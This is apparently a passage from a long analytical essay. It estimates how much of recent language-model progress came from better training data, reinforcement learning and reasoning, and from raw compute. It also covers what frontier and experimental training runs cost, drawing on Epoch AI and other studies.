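*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) argues that forecasters should divide progress into compute, algorithms and data instead of calling everything except compute "algorithmic". Its main example is the 2025 Chinese model Qwen3, which performs far better than Llama 2 despite having an almost identical architecture and training setup. Millidge attributes the improvement to a larger training set that developers matched much more closely to the skills people test.

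He compares this to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the twentieth century. A child drilled for an exam will beat an equally gifted child who has never seen one. Llama 2 may well know more about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody measures that. The comparison also weakens the claim, because some of what looks like progress would be better preparation for the tests.

Qwen3 and Llama 2 differ in compute as well as data, so comparing them doesn't show how much each contributed. A forum post by another writer recommending Millidge's essay made a stronger claim and cited Gundlach and colleagues' study as support. One of the study's co-authors replied that the study made no such claim. The study had measured loss, whereas better data may show up mainly in test scores. The post's writer corrected it, and has since said that its title overclaims and that compute deserves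 more of the emphasis.

Millidge proposed a direct test in which models are trained with old and new recipes on both old and new data, using the same compute. He said he would bet heavily that the data matters more.

### Seven recipes crossed with seven collections

Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han published an experiment of this kind in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published training recipe, ranging from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and one public text collection, ranging from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. Their training runs used between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP.

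Every run used the same tokenizer and passage length. For each pairing and budget, Patel and Han tried several splits between parameters and tokens and kept the one with the lowest loss on unseen text from the same collection. They couldn't use loss to rank the collections, because repetitive text is easy to predict, so they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

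At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data gave a 12.0-fold gain in compute efficiency and newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Because efficiency gains multiply, their contributions are best compared on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, data contributed 66% of the total gain and recipes 34%, a ratio of ln(12.0)/ln(3.7), or about 1.9. Patel and Han summarise the result as 3.24 times more gain from data, but this figure is the ratio of the two multipliers and exaggerates the difference.

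The total is also in doubt. If the two gains were independent, using both would give 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44-fold. When Patel and Han compared the 2019 pairing directly with the 2025 pairing, they measured a gain of 1.57-fold per year, or only about 15-fold over six years. Even the upper end of their error range, 1.65-fold per year, gives only 20-fold.

They nevertheless describe the gains as mostly independent, because adding an effect for the recipe to an effect for the data explains 88% of the variation in scores across the 49 pairings. That statistic can't rule out a large overlap. If both gains grow steadily on a logarithmic scale, the overlap grows in proportion to each, and scores rise evenly with the logarithm of compute, the additive formula would still explain 97% of the variation with a combined gain of 15-fold instead of 44-fold. Few of the 49 pairings combine a new recipe with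 new data, so the overlap barely affects the fit.

With an overlap this large, the split depends on the order of the changes, as it did for the imaginary laboratory. If both separate gains are measured from the 2019 pairing, data accounts for 92% of the total logarithmic gain when it changes first and 52% when it changes second.

### What the small runs leave out

Patel and Han suggest that better recipes are valuable mainly because they make larger runs possible, an effect that small experiments also missed for architecture. Several parts of the OLMo-2 recipe, such as its extra normalisation, may help only in larger models. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites an estimate from xAI of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest pretraining runs, which is 50 million times the largest budget in the experiment.

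Patel and Han carefully tuned only the learning rate, so they think the uncertainty in the recipe gains is larger than their error bars show. One recipe, GPT-NeoX, did worse than GPT-2 on the tests at 10¹⁹ FLOP, although it had a lower loss on a common text collection.

The choice of tests affected how the datasets ranked. Models trained on the Pile, a mixture of 22 sources that include medical papers, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. Most OLMES questions are in ordinary English prose, and training on legal opinions may help little with those. The Pile might have done better than OpenWebText on a test of programming or law.

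UltraFineWeb was also well suited to this experiment. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) reports that the dataset beats an earlier filtered collection when used to train small models from scratch, and Patel and Han trained small models.

The size of the collections, by contrast, probably mattered little. At 20 tokens per parameter, 9 billion tokens are enough for a run of about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so even OpenWebText was large enough for every compute budget. The 12-fold gain therefore came mostly from which text the models saw. A much larger run would also have used up the older collections.

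### Does filtering matter less for large models?

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives a more precise measurement, based on more than 500 models. The researchers ranked web pages by their similarity to practice questions from ten standard tests and kept the top 10%. Averaged over the tests, models trained on these pages needed 4.7 times less compute to reach the same performance as models trained on the unfiltered collection. The gain was 10.4-fold on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but only 1.8-fold on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. The researchers suggest that the gains differ because factual knowledge is concentrated in certain pages, while pages of all kinds provide practice with ordinary language.

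On 39 other tasks, the models trained on text selected to suit the tests scored 44.2, below the 46.3 of models trained with the DCLM-Baseline filter. This is what one would expect from Millidge's comparison with exam preparation.

The best filter also became looser as compute grew. Keeping the top 3% worked best at 10²⁰ FLOP, and keeping 30% worked best at 10²³. The researchers fitted this formula for the percentage to keep:

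F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

The formula gives about 2% at the 10¹⁹ FLOP of Patel and Han's largest runs, so their experiment took place where strict selection helps most. It gives 11% for the 7-billion-parameter runs in *DataComp-LM*, close to the 10% that worked best there. It reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is less than the largest current runs use, but this figure is an extrapolation and applies to a collection that had already been through basic cleaning. The percentage also rose much more slowly when the researchers held model size fixed and added only more text.

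Mohri and colleagues tested whether large models need filtered training data. They took random samples of raw Common Crawl, applied five standard filters, and trained models on each version for as long as it took to reach the lowest loss. Models with 15 million parameters did better on four of the five filtered versions than on the raw text, but models with 330 million or more did better on the raw text if they were trained long enough.

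Deliberately damaged text helped as well. The researchers added pages of randomly shuffled words, and models with 330 million parameters eventually did better with most of these mixtures than without the added pages. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris". Mohri and colleagues think that a large network can process bad text in components that don't interfere with what it learns from good text, while in a small network the two compete for capacity. They prove a version of this for a linear model much simpler than a transformer, so the proof is only suggestive.

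Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on raw text would outperform training on text from a standard filter at about 10³⁰ FLOP, some 2,000 times the compute of the largest current runs. They extrapolated from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to the full 240 trillion. At the 4.1-fold annual growth cited earlier, training runs would take more than five years to reach that scale, and they expect filtering to remain important until then.

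Developers who filter strictly may have to repeat the remaining text, and the evidence on whether this is worthwhile is mixed. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) cites a finding that up to ten passes over strictly filtered text can beat one pass over an unfiltered collection ten times larger. In experiments for *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), a single pass over unfiltered text beat repeated passes over strictly filtered text, though a moderate filter would probably have beaten both. Repetition hurt mixture-of-experts models more than dense ones, and their advantage disappeared as repetition increased. Many of the largest models use the mixture-of-experts design, so most data experiments, which use small dense models, may understate the drawbacks of strict filtering.

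*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion, that filters help mainly by removing bad text at scale and that small, highly selective collections lack variety. Together, these studies suggest that Patel and Han's 12-fold gain would be smaller at the frontier if the filters stayed as strict. They don't suggest it would vanish, because better extraction and moderate filtering still help.

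### How much text is left

Filtering can also run into a limit on supply. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run on D tokens takes 6 × (D/20) × D, or 0.3 × D² FLOP. Mohri and colleagues cite work showing that the benefit of repeating text starts to diminish after about four passes. This gives a rough ceiling for each collection:

| Collection | Tokens | Largest run with one pass (FLOP) | Largest run with four passes (FLOP) |
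|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | 9 billion | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 3.9 × 10²⁰ |
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.8 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.9 × 10²⁵ |
| All the raw text in *DataComp-LM* | 240 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁸ | 2.8 × 10²⁹ |

The best filtered collection in *DataComp-LM* is already too small for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Mohri and colleagues use a ratio of 600 tokens per parameter, following DeepSeek's V4 model. At that ratio, one pass over all 240 trillion tokens of raw text takes only about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest current runs. The raw text looks ample if the ratio is 20 instead.

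Companies have other sources, such as licensed books, newer web pages and their own records, so this date does not mark when text runs out. But Patel and Han point out that most of their collections are different selections from the same web archive, and better selection from a fixed stock can bring only limited gains. They did not test newly gathered text, writing by paid experts or synthetic text.

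Future training may depend less on web text. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) addresses one worry that AI systems would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that such data shortages would slow AI systems' improvement of themselves but would not prevent it from accelerating.

### Text written by models

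One way to add to the supply of training text is to have a language model write new text or rewrite existing text, which is called synthetic text. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC collection has 6.3 trillion tokens, including 1.9 trillion from rewritten web pages. Nvidia had a model rewrite the worst pages once, to clean them up, and the best pages in five different styles.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* makes a rough comparison of training data with and without rewritten text. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 64.9% on the ten standard tests when trained on unfiltered Nemotron-CC, which includes rewritten text, and 63.3% when trained on a web collection without it. The 1.6-point difference is about the same as the gain from applying the DCLM-Baseline filter to that web collection. However, Nemotron-CC had also been deduplicated more thoroughly, and the researchers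 could not check the rewritten pages for leaked test questions.

In distillation, the larger model is called the teacher and the smaller one the student. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took 3% of the compute used to train BERT.

Like the 50-fold saving for Minitron 4B, that figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher. With BERT's training included, producing the first student took 103% of the original compute, so nothing was saved. The saving comes from reusing the teacher. If 15 students of the same size share it, each one's own training plus its share of the teacher's comes to about 10% of the original compute, a tenfold gain. Estimates of algorithmic progress usually include only the student's compute, so when a new model learns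 from synthetic text, compute spent earlier on another model is counted as an improvement in technique.

Distillation and synthetic text might explain some of the fastest estimates. At Anson Ho's best guess of 10-fold per year, efficiency would have improved about a million-fold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and Ho doubts that changes in architecture could account for that. Patel and Han measured only a 15-fold improvement over a similar period, but their measurement excluded synthetic text, later training stages and large runs. However, some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find very fast progress, and Ho is not convinced that the explanation fits the numbers.

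### Scale, technique or a third source

Whether better data counts as scale or as technique depends on how the developer got it. Training on more text of the same kind is scale, because the extra tokens are already counted in training compute. A better filter or extraction tool is a technique. It takes little compute to run, other developers can copy it once it is published, and it lowers the compute needed to reach a given score, as a better architecture does.

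Text from paid specialists fits neither description. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply such data, each have revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from AI laboratories. A laboratory has to buy this data much as it buys chips, and a rival can't reproduce it by reading a paper. The same applies to the practice environments used in reinforcement learning. Millidge's third category is useful here because neither a count of FLOP nor a list of inventions would include the expense.

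The source of the better data matters for forecasts. If most of the past gain came from filtering web text, a group with little money could have found much of it, but the finite supply of web text limits how long such gains can continue. If the gain came from paid experts and the outputs of larger models, it depended on budgets, even though statistical studies counted it as algorithmic progress.

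## Do reinforcement learning and longer reasoning change the answer?

Laboratories buy practice environments for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, combined this training with long written reasoning before each answer. Such models, called reasoning models, did far better on mathematics and science tests with little extra training compute. They are hard to fit into any account that divides progress between bigger pretraining runs and better network designs.

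### How reasoning models learn and answer

A developer begins with a pretrained model and usually trains it briefly on worked solutions. Reinforcement learning then repeats a short cycle:

- The model writes several attempts at a problem, each with reasoning and a final answer.
- A program checks each answer, for example against a known solution, and gives it a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
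- The program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward.
- It adjusts the parameters to make above-average attempts more likely and below-average attempts less likely.

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every attempt gets 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model with random parameters would almost never earn a reward, so developers always start from a pretrained one (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*).

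Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer. Writing 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 20 times the compute of a 500-token reply.

Most of the studies described so far could not have detected these changes. Ho and colleagues (2024) and Gundlach and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which reinforcement learning doesn't aim to improve. Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models. In his 2026 survey for Epoch AI, Anson Ho acknowledges that none of the estimates he collected fully captures post-training (all the training that follows pretraining), because developers have released too little data on it.

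### What the switch to reasoning was worth

Anson Ho and Arden Berg roughly estimated the gain from reasoning models in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025). They fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to test scores for OpenAI's models. They used the curve to find how much pretraining compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model's score, then divided that by the compute of the ordinary model that the reasoning model was probably built from.

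On doctorate-level science questions, o1 performed roughly as well as GPT-4o would have with about 9 times more training compute. Across three tests and several pairs of OpenAI and Anthropic models, the gains were equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 1 to 100, with a central estimate of 10. The reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than their ordinary counterparts.

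Ho and Berg had to guess which models formed a pair. For example, OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. In their curve, the effect of compute also includes other improvements that OpenAI made between its models, which probably makes the gain from reasoning look too small. The gain depends on the task. About 10% of the tests in Epoch AI's collection showed essentially no benefit, and the largest benefits were in areas such as mathematics, where a program can easily check the answer.

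The results suggest that reasoning was plausibly a bigger advance than the transformer, at least on these tests. The gain from reasoning exceeds the 7.2-fold advantage that Ho and colleagues estimated for the transformer, but not the several-hundredfold gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimated by extrapolating to 2023 budgets.

The tenfold figure also leaves out the computation used to answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and turning on its "extended thinking" multiplied that by another 10 to 20, making answers 20 to 60 times longer overall. Ho and Berg credit the training and the longer thinking about equally, so each would account for roughly a threefold gain.

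*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, uses the same data but attributes most of the improvement to longer thinking. Ord compared the two Claude models at equal numbers of tokens and found the older one only slightly below the newer one's trend. The analyses differ partly because Ho and Berg count everything that Claude 3.7 gained without extended thinking as an effect of training, although it was already writing longer answers. The two effects are hard to separate because, as Ord agrees, the training made such long reasoning useful.

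### Why GPT-5 could use less compute than GPT-4.5

Before GPT-5, OpenAI increased training compute about a hundredfold with each full generation of GPT. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 broke this pattern and probably used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5, released earlier the same year.

Until reasoning models appeared, developers typically spent about 100 times more compute on pretraining than on post-training. The new methods let OpenAI get large gains from the small post-training budget. In Epoch AI's illustrative example, if GPT-4.5 cost $200 million in pretraining and $2 million in post-training, the new methods could match its performance with $20 million in pretraining and the same post-training budget. This tenfold saving in pretraining matches Ho and Berg's central estimate and probably comes from it, so it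 doesn't confirm their result.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this would have taken more experiments and practice data than OpenAI had time for, given competition from Anthropic and others.

If the comparison is right, the best model isn't always the one with the most training compute. That doesn't mean pretraining had stopped working. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, uses Meta's eight Llama 3 models to estimate how much a tenfold increase in pretraining should help, and finds that GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 by at least that much. Still, Josh You of Epoch AI suggests in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, that OpenAI was disappointed because GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

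OpenAI's total use of compute almost certainly rose as well. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The final training run can therefore cost less even when the research leading to it costs more.

### The curve that reinforcement learning follows

To treat reinforcement learning as something to scale, researchers need to know how performance changes with the compute they put into it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran experiments totalling more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour. They trained models on mathematics problems and measured the share of attempts that succeeded on 1,000 similar problems they had held back. The results fit this curve:

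R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the success rate after C units of reinforcement-learning compute, and R₀ is the starting rate. A is the ceiling that the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, close to the value for their final recipe in one set of experiments, the model achieves 20% of the possible gain at half of C_mid, 50% at C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid.

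Some design choices changed the ceiling, while others mainly changed how quickly the model approached it.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| A different formula for turning rewards into updates (CISPO instead of the popular DAPO) | Much higher ceiling |
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | Ceiling rises from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Longer reasoning (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | Slower at first, higher ceiling |
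| More problems per update | Slower at first, higher ceiling |
| A larger model | Higher ceiling, passing the smaller model's result with one-sixth of its reinforcement-learning compute |
| Writing attempts continuously instead of in separate rounds | Faster, similar ceiling |
| Different ways of rescaling the rewards | Little difference |

Longer reasoning and larger batches look worse in short runs, as the steeper recipe did in the pretraining example. Compute-equivalent gain can't measure a difference in ceilings, just as it can't for runs that diverge, because no amount of compute will bring a recipe that levels off at 0.52 up to 0.6.

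The two kinds of choice are less distinct than the table implies. When Khatri and colleagues reversed one choice at a time in their finished recipe, most versions reached a similar ceiling, including those without the new update formula or the extra precision. A fix may raise the ceiling of a weak recipe but add little to one that already avoids the problem in another way.

The largest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. This is a useful success, but the curve extrapolated only twofold, while some pretraining laws have extrapolated over several orders of magnitude.

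Newer studies give reason to doubt ceilings estimated from early data. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the S-shaped curve with a straight line in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the first 200 training steps of a 14-billion-parameter model almost perfectly. With nearly twice the compute, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on both mathematics and coding levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. Predictions were also less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics.

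Other results suggest that each setting may need its own scaling law. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) reports that the effect of extra compute depends on how the starting model interacts with the set of practice problems. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained agents to play two video games. A rating based on how often one agent outscored another extrapolated well over a hundredfold increase in compute, but the agents' average game score did not. In one of the games, the best model size did not always grow with compute. Zheng and colleagues argue that scaling laws need not exist for every environment.

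### What reinforcement learning takes from pretraining

Shen and colleagues used chess to study both stages together, because they could afford to repeat the whole process many times. They pretrained models of up to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, trained them on examples of reasoning written as chess moves, then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. Their results fit the following law:

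success rate = f(L) + g × log₁₀(C/C_ref)

L is the loss after pretraining, C is reinforcement-learning compute and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. Models with a lower pretraining loss did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning. The slope g was larger for models pretrained on more data, so those models also improved faster. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern.

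Better pretraining therefore makes reinforcement-learning compute more valuable. The fitted law also implies that the best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning rises with the total budget, from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. These models are far too small to reliably predict the best share for a commercial model, but the results show that the old ratio of 100 to 1 isn't inherently optimal.

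Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new abilities or makes it more likely to use abilities it already has. In the second case, more of the credit belongs to pretraining. One test is whether the original model can solve the same problems when given many attempts. Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning usually raised success on a single attempt at mathematics problems but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On a planning task that the original model rarely solved, both measures rose, from 3.8% to 9.9% for a single attempt and from 34% to 51% for 1,024 attempts.

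They also compared the strategies in the models' written solutions. After reinforcement learning, the model used fewer strategies per question, but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 attempts. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that a strategy is new. A strategy that the original model used 5% of the time would be missing from 44% of sets of 16 attempts (0.95¹⁶).

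The chess results fall between the two positions. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that had been very unlikely, but it also reinforced mistakes.

### How poor are the returns?

Ord, writing in November 2025, argues that reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute for the performance it adds, and that its early success came from starting with very little compute. He measured slopes on OpenAI's published charts for AIME, a mathematics competition. Giving o1 100 times more compute for answering raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Giving it 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised its score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. A later chart covering o1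 and o3 shows a similar slope.

Part of the reason is that the model learns little from each attempt. In pretraining, it gets a correction from every token. In the main runs by Cheng and colleagues, the model wrote about 1.6 million attempts, or up to 27 billion tokens, but received one reward per attempt.

Such poor returns hardly mattered while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the budget. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9%. Once it uses as much as pretraining, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggests that Grok 4 had reached this point by July 2025. Ord expected one or two more jumps before the cost became prohibitive, after which most gains would have to come from longer and more expensive answers.

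He also estimates that matching the jump between two GPT generations would take a million times more reinforcement learning. This figure is much less well supported, because it combines his slopes with estimates from 2021 and 2023, before reasoning models existed, of the value of compute used for answering.

The best reply is that the slopes depend on the recipe and starting model. Khatri and colleagues obtained higher ceilings by changing the recipe, and Shen and colleagues obtained steeper slopes from better pretraining. A developer also pays for training once but pays for longer answers every time. By Ord's rule, ten times more reinforcement learning has about the same effect as three times more reasoning. For a developer that starts by spending equally on reinforcement learning and pretraining, the extra training costs 4.5 times the original training budget, while tripling the length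 of answers adds twice the original spending on answering. The training is therefore cheaper if the developer spends more than 2.25 times as much on answering as on training. The next tenfold increase would require a ratio of 22.5, so the limit still applies, but later.

Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion about the pace. It cites an estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1% of pretraining compute to parity in eight months. Growth that fast can't continue once post-training is large enough that expanding it means expanding the whole training budget. Ord's argument allows for continued progress, but holds that each further gain takes more compute than the last. According to Cheng and colleagues, Meta reported in April 2026 that its Muse Spark model's training scores were still rising in a straight line against the logarithm of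 reinforcement-learning steps, the kind of curve Ord assumed.

### A new method or more compute?

The case that method drove progress is strongest for the first jump. Developers could have used more compute for post-training before 2024, but they had no method that made it worthwhile. Once they found one, a small increase in training compute improved models roughly as much as ten times more pretraining would have. Like the transformer, the method gave developers a reason to run much larger experiments.

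The case for compute is stronger for what followed. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement-learning compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and by a similar amount from Grok 3 to Grok 4. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) claim that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of progress came from post-training alone. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and even if it is true, it wouldn't show how much of the progress came from compute, because the training recipe and the practice problems were changing too. Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI bought hundreds of imitation websites, at about $20,000 each, for models to practise on.

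Separating these causes would require figures that developers do not publish. OpenAI removed the compute values from its original o1 chart, and a later version showed only relative values. Khatri and colleagues put reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero at 3.75% of pretraining compute. Kourabi and Patel estimate about 5% for post-training at the Chinese developer Qwen and less than 5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but neither company has confirmed these estimates. Grok 4's apparent share of 100% comes from a slide in a launch video.

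*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) holds total compute roughly fixed and varies how much goes to model size, attempts, updates and checking answers. Even if the total were published, an outsider would also need that breakdown, the practice problems and the identity of the starting model to tell a better recipe from a larger run.

Without separate compute figures for pretraining and reinforcement learning, an analyst can draw the wrong conclusion about what caused an improvement. Suppose a developer raises reinforcement learning from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% and leaves pretraining unchanged. Total training compute roughly doubles, so an analyst who sees only the total will attribute most of the improvement to better technique, even though reinforcement learning compute rose a hundredfold. The analyst would be right if the developer had instead kept reinforcement learning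 at 5% and improved its technique, but the two cases could look almost the same from outside.

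## How has the cost of testing an idea changed?

The most reliable way to tell whether an improvement came from a better recipe or a larger run is to repeat the run with one thing changed. Almost nobody can afford to do that at the size of the largest models. Small experiments have meanwhile become cheaper, so the gap in size between a typical test and a full-size run is much larger than it once was.

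### What a full-size run costs

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, and a year later it was still the largest training run known to Epoch AI. That is a 25-fold rise in 28 months, or about 4-fold per year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a rate of 5-fold per year for frontier language models since 2020.

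Both compute figures are outside estimates, which can be very imprecise. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. From this, Epoch AI could infer only that training took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4 is labeled "speculative". No reliable public estimate exists for the leading closed models of 2026.

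*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) provides a longer record of dollar costs. According to Our World in Data, its dataset begins in 2016 and covers hardware, energy, cloud rental and staff. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database to chart the record cost of a training run over time. That record rose from under $1 million a decade ago to hundreds of millions by July 2026, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4.

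Training cost rose tenfold between GPT-4 and Grok 4 while compute rose 25-fold, because computation became cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, which comes to 2.5-fold over the 28 months between the two models. In Epoch's long-run trend, training costs grow 3.5-fold per year. At that rate they would have risen 19-fold over the same period, so the record training cost has recently grown more slowly than the trend.

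### From FLOP to dollars

The cost of a run follows from its compute:

cost = C / (useful operations per second per chip × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations (FLOP) per second at the precision developers often use. We assume it performs 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, because it spends part of its time waiting for data. Training Grok 4, which took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would require about 350 million chip-hours and cost about $700 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. A test of 10²¹ FLOP would cost about $1,400.

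Epoch AI estimates a lower cost for Grok 4, $490 million for 246 million chip-hours. Together with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, those hours imply that the chips ran at 57% of their maximum speed. Either xAI ran them unusually well or one of the two estimates is off, and Epoch AI warns that both rely on vague public statements. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% of maximum speed for pretraining on the H800, a related chip with slower memory and connections. At 15%, a run of Grok 4's size would cost about $1.9 billion.

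With the assumptions of 40% and $2, some of the runs from earlier sections would cost the following on current chips.

| Run | FLOP | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 1.2-billion-parameter model in the Tencent team's re-test | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 115 | $230 |
| A test of 10²¹ FLOP | 10²¹ | 690 | $1,400 |
| The largest xLSTM run | 8.5 × 10²² | 59,000 | $120,000 |
| Chinchilla | 5.9 × 10²³ | 410,000 | $820,000 |
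| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 14 million | $28 million |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 350 million | $700 million |

Real small tests cost somewhat more than this, because short jobs keep chips less busy than long ones.

Chinchilla was a full-size trial of a new rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. Testing a similar rule at Grok 4's size would cost about 850 times as much.

A fair comparison also needs more than one run. The Tencent team's 20 models would cost about $4,600 at the prices in the table. Twenty runs of Grok 4's size would cost $9.8 billion, even at Epoch AI's lower price. One such run takes more than three months on 100,000 chips, so twenty in a row would take over five years. Epoch AI finds that training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold per year since 2020, and sees economic reasons to keep runs under about nine months.

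Small tests have become cheaper. If chip performance per dollar improves by 49% per year, a test that costs $1,400 now would have cost about $4,600 three years earlier. Over the same length of time, a full-size run became 43 times more expensive on the trend of 3.5-fold growth per year.

The change is smaller for the richest laboratories because their budgets have grown too. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that compute spending is growing 4-fold per year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI, close to the 3.5-fold growth in the cost of a run. These companies can probably afford about as many full-size runs per year as before, but that is still far too few for trial and error.

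### How laboratories divide their compute

Most of the compute that developers use for research and development (R&D) doesn't go into the models they release. Denain and Wu compared each developer's R&D compute spending with the estimated cost of its final training runs, the runs that directly produced released models. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026.

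| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share used for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

All three shares are uncertain. OpenAI's total comes from press reports about documents for investors, which gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and therefore counted $2 billion of research. The estimated cost of GPT-4.5, the largest item among OpenAI's final runs, depends on guesses about the number of chips (40,000 to 100,000), the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the hourly price ($1.50 to $3). It ranges from $130 million with all three at the low end to $1.2 billion with all three at the high end. Excluding MiniMax's video models lowers its share to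 12.2%, but that figure is too low because Denain and Wu could not also remove the video experiments from the total.

The remaining 77–90% of the spending also covers synthetic data and models that are never released, so only part of it goes to testing ideas. These percentages also measure money rather than computation. Experiments use chips less efficiently than a long final run does. If they were half as efficient, a final run with 10% of the spending would account for 18% of the FLOP. Even with these corrections, the three companies spent much more on working out what to train than on the final training runs.

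More recent figures are larger but less detailed. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. The outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. The filing doesn't separate final runs from experiments, so it is unclear whether the OpenAI pattern of 2024 still holds at a frontier laboratory.

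Developers run these experiments to be sure of the method before making the large bet, according to Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer. Transformer also mentions a suspicion that Grok 4 shows what happens without that assurance. xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet it was not clearly better than smaller rivals. Perhaps xAI lacked improvements that other laboratories had found, though this is a guess about a single model.

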